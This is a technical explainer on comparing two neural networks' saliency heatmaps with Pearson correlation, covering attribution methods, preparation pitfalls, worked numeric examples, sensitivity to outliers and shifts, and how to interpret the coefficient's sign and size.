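# Comparing saliency heatmaps from two neural networks with Pearson correlation, and its sensitivity to outliers

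## What saliency heatmaps are and why two networks' heatmaps are compared

A saliency heatmap is a grid of numbers that scores how much each part of an input, usually an image, mattered to a neural network's output. Researchers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map, and they call the procedure that produces it from a network and an input an attribution method. To find out whether two networks rely on the same parts of an image, researchers often make a heatmap from each network, flatten both grids into lists in the same order, and compute the Pearson correlation between the lists. The result is a single number between −1 and 1 that takes little computation, but a few extreme cells in either heatmap can largely determine it.

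The chapter *Saliency Maps*, from an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses a photograph of a dog guarding a book as an example. VGG-16, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image) that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, gave its highest probability, 35%, to "greyhound". A heatmap holds a score for every pixel, and a plot colours the scores to show where the high ones cluster. For the same network, photograph and category, the attribution method known as plain gradients gives high scores to the dog and, oddly, some patches around the book, while another method, Grad-CAM, gives them only to the book. As the chapter points out, there is no ground truth to show which heatmap is right, so anyone comparing two networks' heatmaps needs some idea of what the attribution method does.

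### How attribution methods produce a heatmap

Computing a plain-gradient heatmap takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass gives the score for the chosen category, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The backward pass gives each pixel's entry in the heatmap, which is the derivative of that score with respect to the pixel. A positive entry means that a small increase in the pixel's value would raise the score for "greyhound", and a negative entry means that it would lower the score. The heatmap is therefore signed, and separates evidence for the output from evidence against it. Many plots show only the absolute values, which gives an unsigned heatmap of how strongly each pixel affects the score, but not in which direction.

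Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer outputs a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get its weight, takes the weighted sum of the maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap is smooth, coarse and unsigned. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), the grid before enlargement measured 14 by 14 for an image of 448 by 448 pixels, so 196 computed values became 200,704 pixel scores.

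Dropping the negative values is a convention that some people don't follow. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) kept both signs in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, where they used Grad-CAM on networks that predict how authentic people will find an image. Such a network outputs a rating, so a region can push the output down as well as up. Software may return either version, so it helps to check which.

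Masking methods cover part of the image, run the network again and record how the output changes, without examining the network's internals. Re Depaolini and Hasson centred blank squares with sides of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel in turn and averaged the drop in the predicted rating. This took around two hours per image for their 60 networks. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs far fewer runs. In their set-up, it divided the image into at most 150 patches of similar colour and texture, then made 1,200 altered copies, keeping each patch with probability 0.7 and otherwise filling it with the image's average colour. It then fitted a linear regression to predict the network's output from which patches were present, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and used each patch's coefficient as its score.

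Both masking methods give signed heatmaps, in which a positive score means that covering the region lowers the output. LIME's scores, however, describe a regression that only approximates the network. In this study, R² (the share of variation that the regression reproduced) ranged from about 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the network. Two LIME heatmaps can therefore differ because the networks differ or because one of the regressions fitted badly.

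No standard specifies whether a heatmap should include negative values. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how papers define the properties of explanations, notes that some attribution methods assign both positive and negative weights, while others assign only non-negative ones.

### What people want to learn from the comparison

Test accuracy measures how often a network is right but not how it reaches its answers, so people who want to know whether two networks work alike also compare other evidence, such as saliency heatmaps. For example, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes two convolutional networks that classify wafer defects, both with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of about 0.90. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same wafer rarely peaked in the same quarter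 of the image. This is weaker evidence of different strategies than it may seem, because the heatmaps hardly changed from one wafer to the next and did not trace the defects.

People often compare heatmaps to see whether retraining changed anything. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten variants of each of six architectures (layouts of a network's layers). Within an architecture, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same image had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. However, the researchers retrained only the last few layers and froze the rest, so all ten variants shared their feature maps. I expect full retraining would change the heatmaps more.

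Re Depaolini and Hasson found low to moderate agreement between heatmaps from different architectures when they used Grad-CAM and, for most pairs, almost none when they used pixel masking. Stefani and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The average Pearson correlation between the two networks' heatmaps was about 0.74 on photographs of birds, 0.70 on faces and 0.22 on chest X-rays. Stefani and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and a different attribution method for the transformer, so some of the disagreement may come from the methods.

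Comparing heatmaps can also show the effect of changing the training data. In *An approach based on class activation maps*, Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) studied data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images (cropped, blurred, recoloured) to make a network more robust. They trained a baseline network on the ordinary data and other networks on augmented data, then compared each augmented network's Grad-CAM heatmaps with the baseline's. This is the cleanest of the designs described here because the architecture, attribution method and initial weights all stay fixed.

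A team that wants to replace a network it has examined and trusts, perhaps with a smaller or faster one, may also compare heatmaps to check that the candidate relies on the same regions as the trusted network, which serves as the reference. A candidate that closely agrees with the reference shares its flaws as well as its strengths. Two networks can also produce similar heatmaps that both match human gaze poorly, as Stefani and colleagues point out.

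### Why looking at the heatmaps is not enough

The obvious way to compare heatmaps is to put them side by side. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), on detecting AI-generated satellite images, did this with 20 sample images for a convolutional network and 8 for a vision transformer. It interpreted the heatmaps as showing that the convolutional network relies on fine local texture and the transformer on wider context, such as the curve of a road. That may well be true, but 28 hand-picked heatmaps cannot establish how often, and the paper again used a different attribution method for each network.

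A large study can produce too many heatmaps to compare by hand. Dorneles and colleagues tested seven kinds of augmentation with three random seeds each, which gave them 21 networks to compare with the baseline on 10,000 test images. Checking the resulting 210,000 pairs of heatmaps would take one person about 580 hours at ten seconds a pair. A correlation coefficient reduces each pair to a number, which researchers can average, sort and plot.

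Comparing heatmaps by eye is also biased. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) report in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that visual comparison depends mostly on the highest values and the range of the colour scale, while viewers barely notice small values. Visual inspection is still useful, mostly for finding unusual cases that an average hides.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

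Suppose each heatmap has n cells. Flattening turns the heatmap from network A into a list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and the heatmap from network B into a list y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, where xᵢ and yᵢ refer to the same place in the image. Write x̄ and ȳ for the means of the two lists. Pearson correlation is then

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

with each sum running over all n cells. The numerator takes every cell, measures how far its score lies from the average of its own heatmap, and multiplies the two deviations. The product is positive where both heatmaps are above their averages or both below, and negative where one is above and the other below. The denominator rescales the total by the spread of the two lists, which keeps r between −1 and 1. Put more briefly, r is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations.

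A value of 1 means that the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between the lists. Because r measures fit to a line, it doesn't depend on the scale or offset of the scores. Multiplying every score in one heatmap by 5 and adding 3, for example, leaves r unchanged. This is often useful, because one network's gradients may be ten times larger than another's. But r also doesn't measure how strongly either output depends on the image, so two heatmaps with the same pattern and very different magnitudes have a correlation of 1.

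Spearman correlation, usually written ρ, is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Replace the smallest score in each list by 1, the next smallest by 2 and so on, give tied cells the average of the ranks they occupy, and put the ranks into the formula above:

ρ = r(rank(x), rank(y))

It reaches 1 whenever the two heatmaps put the cells in the same order, however uneven the gaps between the scores.

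In an invented example, two four-cell heatmaps have scores 1, 2, 3, 4 from network A and 1, 2, 3, 10 from network B. The deviations from the mean are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 for A and −3, −2, −1, 6 for B. Their products sum to 14 and their squares sum to 5 and 50, so Pearson's r is 14/√(5 × 50), or about 0.89. Both heatmaps rank the cells in the same order, so Spearman's ρ is exactly 1. The two coefficients differ only because of B's last cell, which contributes 9 of the 14 in the numerator of r.

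### Where the practice came from

The practice of correlating attention maps began in research on human gaze, before anyone drew heatmaps for modern image classifiers. In that field, a "saliency map" is a prediction of where people will look in an image, often computed from contrasts in colour, brightness and orientation. In *Empirical Validation of the Saliency-based Model of Visual Attention*, Ouerhani, von Wartburg and colleagues (2003) built a human attention map by adding up an impulse at each point where a viewer's eyes had rested. This map had the same format as the computed one, so the two could be compared numerically. They found a positive correlation, according to *Paying Attention to Symmetry*, a later paper on what draws the eye.

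By 2016 the measure was routine in that field, where it was called CC, for correlation coefficient. Bylinskii and colleagues counted seven surveys of gaze prediction that had used it and recommended it as one of two suitable scores for the MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of gaze-prediction models. *Maps of Visual Importance* (2017) followed them in using CC to compare two sets of human gaze heatmaps, and found a mean of 0.766 over 100 images. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) correlated the gaze of ten people over 33 scenes with maps built from points that OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted, and got a mean r of 0.515.

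Researchers first used correlation in the study of neural-network explanations to test attribution methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used it to see whether heatmaps change when random weights replace a network's learned ones. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, then measured how much a heatmap changes when a little noise is added to the image. They used Pearson correlation among other scores and credited the 2018 paper for the choice. But Adebayo and colleagues had applied Pearson only to histograms of gradients, which summarize the edges in each heatmap. They had compared the heatmaps themselves with Spearman correlation and a structural similarity index. Applying Pearson to the raw cells is closer to what the gaze researchers had done.

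Also in 2020, Tang and colleagues compared heatmaps from networks trained on differently augmented versions of MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits. Dorneles and colleagues built on that study and reported both Pearson and Spearman correlations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reported both when it repeated the 2018 test on a new transformer. Stefani and colleagues now use the same Pearson formula to compare a network's heatmaps with human gaze and to compare one network's heatmaps with another's.

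## Preparing two heatmaps and computing the coefficient

Computing r takes one line of code, but its value depends on how the researcher makes the two heatmaps and turns them into lists. *Agree to Disagree* (2021), on networks that share an architecture but differ in training, gives a notation for this comparison. Two trained versions of a model, Yᵃ and Yᵇ, receive the same input x. The same explanation method E produces a heatmap from each, and a measure D compares E(Yᵃ(x)) with E(Yᵇ(x)). Only the network changes. If anything else did, D would reflect that difference too.

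### Input, attribution method and layer

Both networks should receive the same image, framed in the same way. This is easy to get wrong because pretrained networks often come with their own resizing and cropping code. Re Depaolini and Hasson resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224 for all their networks. If network A received this crop while network B received the whole image shrunk to 224 by 224, the heatmaps would have the same size and line up at the centre, but they would be misaligned by 14 pixels near the edges. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) avoided a similar problem by keeping the same aspect ratio for the images fed to a classifier and to a gaze-prediction network. If two networks need different crops, the remedy is to map both heatmaps back onto the original image and compare only the area that both networks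 received.

Colour normalization changes pixel values without moving anything, so each network should get the normalization it was trained with. Random training steps, such as random cropping and dropout (which switches off random units), should be off for both networks.

Both heatmaps should also come from the same attribution method, since the method can affect a heatmap as much as the network does. Stefani and colleagues made heatmaps from one ResNet-50 with three related methods, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, and correlated each set with human gaze. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the output drops without it, while Score-CAM weights each one by the network's output when the map is used as a mask on the image. On chest X-rays, the average r was 0.15 with Grad-CAM, 0.21 with Ablation-CAM and 0.35 with Score-CAM. On photographs of birds, the three averages were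 much closer, between 0.69 and 0.74.

Two saliency methods with different names are sometimes interchangeable, but finding out requires comparing their heatmaps. HiResCAM leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over each feature map, yet in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) the two methods' example heatmaps differed by at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ on a scale from 0 to 1.

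Even when the same saliency method is used for both networks, the correlation depends on the method chosen. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared five convolutional networks with compressed copies that store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. For MobileNetV2, one of the five, the average correlation between the original's heatmaps and the 8-bit copy's was 0.81 with Grad-CAM and 0.38 with LIME. Some of that gap may be noise, because LIME alters the input image at random. Running LIME twice on the same network with different random seeds would show how far this noise alone lowers r.

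If the two networks share an architecture, Grad-CAM can simply use the last convolutional layer of each. If they don't, those layers may differ in grid size and in how much processing follows them, so they are only roughly equivalent. Using an earlier layer may give a different result. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained networks of one architecture from different random weights and paired each unit with its most similar counterpart on the same layer of another network. The paired units correlated best in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth. The study compared activations rather than heatmaps, but Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from such activations.

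The write-up should also describe any extra processing of the layer. Before making their Grad-CAM heatmaps, Re Depaolini and Hasson pruned each network separately by switching off feature maps whose removal reduced the prediction error. Their correlations therefore compare heatmaps from the pruned networks.

### The class to explain

A classifier has one output per class, and each output has its own heatmap. If both networks predict the same class, that class is the natural choice to explain. If they disagree, the researcher can explain each network's own prediction or pick one fixed class for both, such as the correct label.

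Explaining each network's own prediction shows the basis for the decision it actually made, which is why Dorneles and colleagues chose this approach for their data-augmentation study. But the two heatmaps may then explain different classes. If one network predicts "pizza" and the other "steak", a low r may mean that they use the image differently, or only that the evidence for pizza and the evidence for steak lie in different places. Explaining the same class for both networks removes this ambiguity, but sometimes that class is one that a network did not predict.

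The choice can even change the sign of r. Rabbi and colleagues separately analyzed images that the original network classified correctly but the compressed copy got wrong. For photographs of pizza and steak, the average r between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the original and the 8-bit copy was negative for every architecture, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05. They concluded that when compression changes a network's answer, the network tends to rely on different regions of the image. However, they say Grad-CAM explains "the target class" without specifying whether both networks had the same target class.

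If each heatmap explained its own network's prediction, a negative r would be unsurprising, because with only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. For example, a hypothetical network might score four cells 3, 1, −1, −3 for "pizza" and −3, −1, 1, 3 for "steak". Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which leaves 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 3. Their correlation is −0.67, although both come from the same network. In another test in the same paper, Rabbi and colleagues fixed the class at the original network's prediction. Doing the same here would have ruled out this explanation.

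It makes sense to report separately the images on which the networks disagree, and to compute r both ways for them. It also helps to check that the class numbers refer to the same classes in both networks, because output 3 may be "cat" in one and "dog" in the other. Networks with a single output, such as those that predict authenticity ratings, don't have this problem.

### From scores to two lists

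**Colour channels.** Plain gradients give three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. People combine these into one score by adding them, averaging them, or taking the largest absolute value. The results can differ a lot, since channel scores of 2, −2 and 0 add up to 0 but have a largest absolute value of 2. Either rule is defensible, but both heatmaps need the same one. Grad-CAM and LIME already give one score per location.

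**Resolution.** The two grids must have the same number of cells. Stefani and colleagues started with a 28 by 28 heatmap from the transformer and a 14 by 14 heatmap from the convolutional network. They enlarged both by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. This makes the lists equal in length, but the coarse heatmap still lacks the detail of the fine one, so r may stay below 1 even when both networks rely on the same regions. Averaging the fine heatmap over blocks of two by two cells would put both on the 14 by 14 grid and remove this difference in detail.

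The researcher then has to decide whether to keep negative scores. In the pizza and steak example, the original scores have a correlation of −1. Setting the negatives to zero gives −0.67. Taking absolute values turns both lists into 3, 1, 1, 3, so r becomes +1. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, prints a warning that taking absolute values may destroy or skew information, as it does here.

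There can still be good reasons to drop the signs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses absolute values when it compares a network's heatmap with one from a copy with randomized weights, because sign conventions may differ between the two. Stefani and colleagues removed the negative scores from one network's heatmaps to compare them with human gaze, which has no negative values. Neither reason applies when you compare two trained networks using the same signed attribution method, so I would keep the signs in that case unless the question is only how strongly each region matters.

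If only one heatmap is signed, it has to be converted to match the other. Setting its negative values to zero makes it comparable to an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, and taking absolute values makes it comparable to a heatmap of absolute gradients.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose two neighbouring cells have scores of −4 and 2. Interpolating first gives a halfway value of −1, which becomes 0 when negatives are removed. Setting negatives to 0 first changes the scores to 0 and 2, so the halfway value is 1. Rescaling before handling the negatives turns the scores −2, 0, 2 into 0, 0.5, 1, which leaves no negatives to remove and means that taking absolute values changes nothing.

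The cells can be flattened in any order, as long as it is the same for both heatmaps. The order can differ by accident because some libraries store an image as height by width and others as width by height. On a square grid this mismatch raises no error, because the flattened lists still have the same length. A good test is to run one heatmap through the code used for each network and correlate the two results, which should give exactly 1.

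The lists should contain the raw scores rather than the colours of a plotted heatmap, because plotting alters the values. The malware study, for example, scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, enlarged it, coloured it with the jet scale, and blended it with the original image at an opacity of 0.45. Jet runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red, so the lowest and highest scores both look dark in greyscale.

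Blending is worse because it puts the same image in both pictures. Suppose the heatmap has a weight of 0.45 and the image 0.55. For simplicity, suppose also that the heatmaps are grey, have the same variance as the image, and are uncorrelated with it and with each other. The blended pictures then have a correlation of 0.55² / (0.45² + 0.55²), or about 0.60, all of which comes from the image.

### A worked example

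Here are two invented heatmaps, already prepared, on a grid of three by three cells:

| | A, column 1 | A, column 2 | A, column 3 | B, column 1 | B, column 2 | B, column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Flattening them row by row gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 5, 2, 0, 1, 0 for A and 0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 3, 0, 1, 0 for B. Each list adds up to 9, so both means are 1. The next step is to subtract 1 from every score and multiply the results cell by cell:

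| Cell | A | B | A − 1 | B − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 (centre) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The products add up to 18. The squared deviations add up to 22 for A and 18 for B, so

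r = 18 / √(22 × 18) = 18 / 19.90 ≈ 0.90.

The centre cell contributes 12 of the 18 in the numerator. The four cells where both heatmaps are 0 contribute another 4 because each 0 is below its heatmap's average, so shared empty areas count as agreement.

A flattening error can easily go unnoticed. In this example, reading A row by row for one list and column by column for the other gives r = 20/22, or 0.91, which looks plausible even though a heatmap compared with itself should give 1.

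Pearson's r is undefined if either heatmap is constant, because every deviation from that heatmap's mean is zero and the formula gives 0/0. This can happen with Grad-CAM when the weighted sum of the feature maps is negative everywhere, since setting negatives to zero then leaves an empty heatmap. Numerical software typically returns "not a number", and any ordinary average that includes this value also becomes "not a number". Stefani and colleagues adopt the convention that 0/0 equals 0 for their similarity measures. For r, that would record "no linear relation" for a pair in which at least one heatmap has no variation to correlate. It is better to leave such pairs out and report how many there were. Heatmaps that are constant except for rounding errors need the same treatment, because the software will compute r from those errors and return a number.

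### Why people choose Pearson correlation

The main reason for using Pearson's r is that it ignores differences in scale. Li and colleagues gave the same reason in 2015 for using correlation to compare units across networks. When they matched the units again using mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, they found much the same pairs.

Changing the scale or offset of one heatmap's scores does not change r. If every score xᵢ becomes axᵢ + b, with a > 0, the mean becomes ax̄ + b, so each deviation becomes a(xᵢ − x̄). The offset b cancels in the subtraction, and the factor a cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of r.

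Two common ways of rescaling heatmaps have this form. The first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. In the worked example, this divides A by 5 and B by 4. The sum of products becomes 18/20 = 0.9, the sums of squares become 22/25 = 0.88 and 18/16 = 1.125, and r is again 0.9/√(0.88 × 1.125) = 0.90. The second makes the scores add up to 1, which here divides both heatmaps by 9 and also leaves r unchanged. Stefani and colleagues apply both rescalings after resampling each heatmap and removing negative scores. Of these steps, only the resampling and the removal of negative scores can change r.

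If the scores in a signed heatmap add up to a negative number, dividing the heatmap by that sum flips the sign of its scores and therefore reverses the sign of r.

Operations that treat some scores differently from others do change r. Taking absolute values or removing negative scores changes it, as the pizza and steak scores showed. So does clipping, which replaces every score above a limit with that limit. Clipping both heatmaps in the worked example at 3 lowers r from 0.90 to 0.88.

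Pearson correlation is also symmetric, so neither network has to serve as the reference, and it is bounded. The bounds of −1 and 1 follow from a geometric reading of the formula. Treat the two lists of deviations, u = x − x̄ and v = y − ȳ, as arrows in a space with n dimensions. Then

r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of products and ‖u‖ is the length of u. This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Wang and Vallejo describe the coefficient as the correlation "after mean-centring both maps", and the centring is what separates it from the ordinary cosine similarity that many software libraries offer.

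The difference matters for unsigned heatmaps because, without negative scores, the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 0 and any overlap raises it. Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed both measures to detect networks applied to the wrong kind of X-ray. They compared each Grad-CAM heatmap with an average heatmap from a reference network. For networks trained on a different kind of X-ray, the mean cosine was 0.39 and the mean Pearson correlation was −0.02, compared with 0.70 and 0.40 for networks trained on the right kind. The 0.39 alone might suggest that the unsuitable networks partly agreed with the reference, although their mean correlation was close to zero.

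A second equivalent formula connects r to the differences between the heatmaps. Standardize each list by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (computed with n, not n − 1), and call the results zₓ and z_y. The mean square of each standardized list is 1, and the mean of their products is r. Expanding the square gives

mean of (zₓ − z_y)² = 1 + 1 − 2r, so r = 1 − ½ × mean of (zₓ − z_y)².

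In the worked example, the mean squared difference is 0.191, so r is 1 − 0.191/2, or about 0.90. If all heatmaps have the same mean and standard deviation, ranking pairs from most to least similar therefore gives the same order whether we use r or the mean squared difference.

### What flattening loses

r does not depend on which cells were neighbours before flattening, because the formula adds up one term per cell and the order of the terms does not matter. Shuffling the nine cells of A and B in the same way would destroy any spatial pattern in the heatmaps and still give 0.90.

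As a result, r treats a near miss like any other miss. Move every column of A one place to the right, and bring the last column round to the front:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This grid has the same scores as the original A, but the peak has moved by one cell. The products of the two grids' deviations from their means add up to 1, and each grid's squared deviations add up to 22, so r = 1/22, or about 0.05. A person looking at the two heatmaps would probably say they highlight almost the same place.

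A shift lowers r more when the highlighted areas are narrow. For a single bell-shaped peak with standard deviation σ on a large empty background, a shift of d pixels gives r ≈ exp(−d²/4σ²). The 14-pixel error from mismatched cropping would reduce r to about 0.88 for a broad peak with σ = 20, and to about 0.14 for a narrow one with σ = 5. Small misalignments that would ruin a comparison of fine-grained gradients therefore have much less effect on a comparison of smooth Grad-CAM heatmaps. Blurring both heatmaps before flattening, or using a measure that is less sensitive to shifts, raises the score when highlighted areas are close but not aligned.

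## Reading the sign and the size of the coefficient

The coefficient is positive if cells that score above average in one heatmap tend to score above average in the other, and negative if they tend to score below average there. Scores are compared with each heatmap's own mean rather than with zero, so the meaning of a negative coefficient depends on whether the heatmaps are signed.

### Unsigned heatmaps

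Scores in an unsigned heatmap measure only strength, so a negative r can only mean that the two networks give high scores to different places. Comparisons of Grad-CAM heatmaps sometimes produce a negative r, as in the data-augmentation study by Dorneles and colleagues.

Strongly negative values are rare, though, because of how r treats small highlighted areas. Suppose each heatmap gives a score of 1 to a share p of its cells and 0 to the rest, and the two heatmaps have a share f of their highlighted cells in common. The covariance is then fp − p² and each variance is p − p², so

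r = (f − p) / (1 − p).

| Share of the image highlighted (p) | r with no overlap | r with half the highlighted cells in common | r with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 20% | −0.25 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Two heatmaps that each highlight 5% of the image and have no highlighted cell in common get an r of −0.05, which looks like "no relation". For simple heatmaps like these, r reaches −1 only if each highlights exactly the half of the image that the other leaves out. When the highlights are small, r therefore can't go much below zero.

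Stefani and colleagues also tested Vision Mamba, a network that processes the patches of an image as a sequence. The average r between its heatmaps and those of ResNet-50 was 0.16 on birds, −0.01 on chest X-rays and −0.04 on faces. They concluded that Vision Mamba uses a fundamentally different visual logic, and cited a correlation of −0.11 on faces. However, their results tables show that −0.11 is the correlation between Vision Mamba's heatmaps and human gaze. The correlation of −0.04 between the networks has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images, so the values scatter around zero rather than being consistently negative. They describe Vision Mamba's heatmaps on faces as sparse and point-like, and such heatmaps would give correlations near zero if they rarely overlapped with the other network's. The attribution methods also differed, as in the comparison of ResNet-50 with the transformer.

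In research on human gaze, a negative r has a simpler meaning because one of the maps is the ground truth, a record of where people looked. Khatoonabadi, Bajić and Shan (2016) point out in *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* that a gaze-prediction model with an r of −1 has swapped the salient and non-salient places, so inverting its map would make it accurate. When both heatmaps come from networks, neither is the ground truth, so a negative r is no reason to invert either one.

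### Signed heatmaps

With signed heatmaps, a negative r has a second possible cause. The same place may count for the output in one network and against it in the other. In this invented example, two networks score five patches of a photograph for the class "wolf":

| Patch | Network A | Network B | A, absolute value | B, absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
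| Trees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collar | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The signed scores have a correlation of −0.82, because snow is strong evidence for "wolf" in network A and strong evidence against it in network B. Taking absolute values makes the two lists identical, so r becomes 1, as it did with the pizza and steak scores. Setting negative scores to zero instead gives −0.05, because snow then disappears from B's heatmap. Absolute values can show whether both networks use the snow, but not whether they use it in the same way, which is probably what someone comparing them wants to know.

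The uncentred cosine similarity helps distinguish the two causes of a negative r, because it can fall below zero only if some cells have opposite signs in the two heatmaps. A negative r with a positive cosine suggests that the heatmaps mainly highlight different places, while a negative cosine means that opposing evidence outweighs shared evidence. In the wolf example the cosine is −0.85.

r can also be positive when the two networks' scores have opposite signs. If three patches score 3, 2, 1 in one network and −1, −2, −3 in the other, every patch counts for the output in the first and against it in the second, but r is exactly 1 because subtracting the means removes the difference in sign. This could happen with a masking method if covering any part of the image lowered one network's output and raised the other's. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the means, so it is negative here (−0.71).

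### What r = 0 leaves open

An r of zero rules out a linear relation but not other kinds. Suppose one heatmap has the scores −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the other has their squares, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. The first heatmap completely determines the second, but r is 0 because the left half of the pattern falls while the right half rises. Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently a relation runs in one direction, is also 0. A researcher could get this result by accidentally comparing a signed heatmap with one whose scores the software had squared or converted to absolute values. A scatter plot of the two heatmaps' scores would show the U or V shape.

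Stefani and colleagues argue that two heatmaps can highlight the same region but have an r near 0 if the scores inside the region are unrelated. They use this to explain why Vision Mamba's heatmaps on chest X-rays had an r of −0.01 with a radiologist's gaze but a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.82. That measure treats each heatmap as a probability distribution and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. In their reading, the network finds the right region but assigns the wrong scores within it.

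This explanation works only under narrow conditions. Suppose both heatmaps are zero outside a shared region that covers a share p of the image. Inside it, their scores are independent, with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

r = 1 / [1 + (s/m)² / (1 − p)].

If the region covers 20% of the image and s is half of m, r is 0.76, even though the scores inside the region are unrelated. All of this correlation comes from the contrast between the region and the empty rest of the image. With the same scores, the region has to cover 99% of the image for r to fall to 0.04. A similarity of 0.82 with an r near 0 therefore fits two heatmaps spread over nearly the whole image better than two that pick out the same part of a lung.

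### Why 0.5 does not mean "half the same"

The usual way to interpret the size of r is to square it. As Rusakov (2022), in *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient*, explains, r² is the proportion of the variation in one variable that a researcher could predict from the other. An r of 0.5 therefore means that the best straight-line prediction from network A's heatmap accounts for a quarter of the variance in network B's. The typical error of that prediction, as a share of the error from guessing B's mean everywhere, is √(1 − r²):

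| r | r² | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 14% |

At r = 0.5, knowing A's heatmap reduces the error by only 13%. The table also shows that the same increase in r removes more error when r is higher. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 removes 8 percentage points of error, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 27.

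An r of 0.5 does correspond to a half in one situation, when each heatmap is the sum of the same pattern and its own independent noise, and the noise has the same variance as the pattern. Half of each heatmap's variance then comes from the shared pattern, but this doesn't mean that half of the cells or regions match. The two networks might rely on exactly the same regions, with a noisy attribution method accounting for the rest of the variance.

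The same overlap can also give different values of r. In the earlier table of two-level heatmaps, pairs that shared half of their highlighted cells had an r of 0.47 when the highlights covered 5% of the image, but 0 when they covered 50%, because chance alone would then produce that much overlap.

### Reference points from human gaze

A value of r is easier to judge next to values from comparisons that people already understand. Bylinskii and colleagues provided such a set for human gaze. Thirty-nine people looked at each of 300 photographs for two seconds, and the researchers blurred the points where their eyes had rested into one smooth heatmap per photograph. They then correlated these heatmaps with several simple alternatives:

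| Map compared with the human gaze heatmap | Average r |
|---|---|
| Gaze of an unlimited number of people (extrapolated) | 1.00 |
| Gaze of one person | 0.53 |
| A blob at the centre of the image | 0.38 |
| Human gaze heatmap from another photograph | 0.20 |
| Random values | 0.00 |

For the first row, they measured how well groups of 1 to 19 people predicted the gaze of other groups of the same size, and extended the trend. For the second, they compared each person's gaze with everyone else's.

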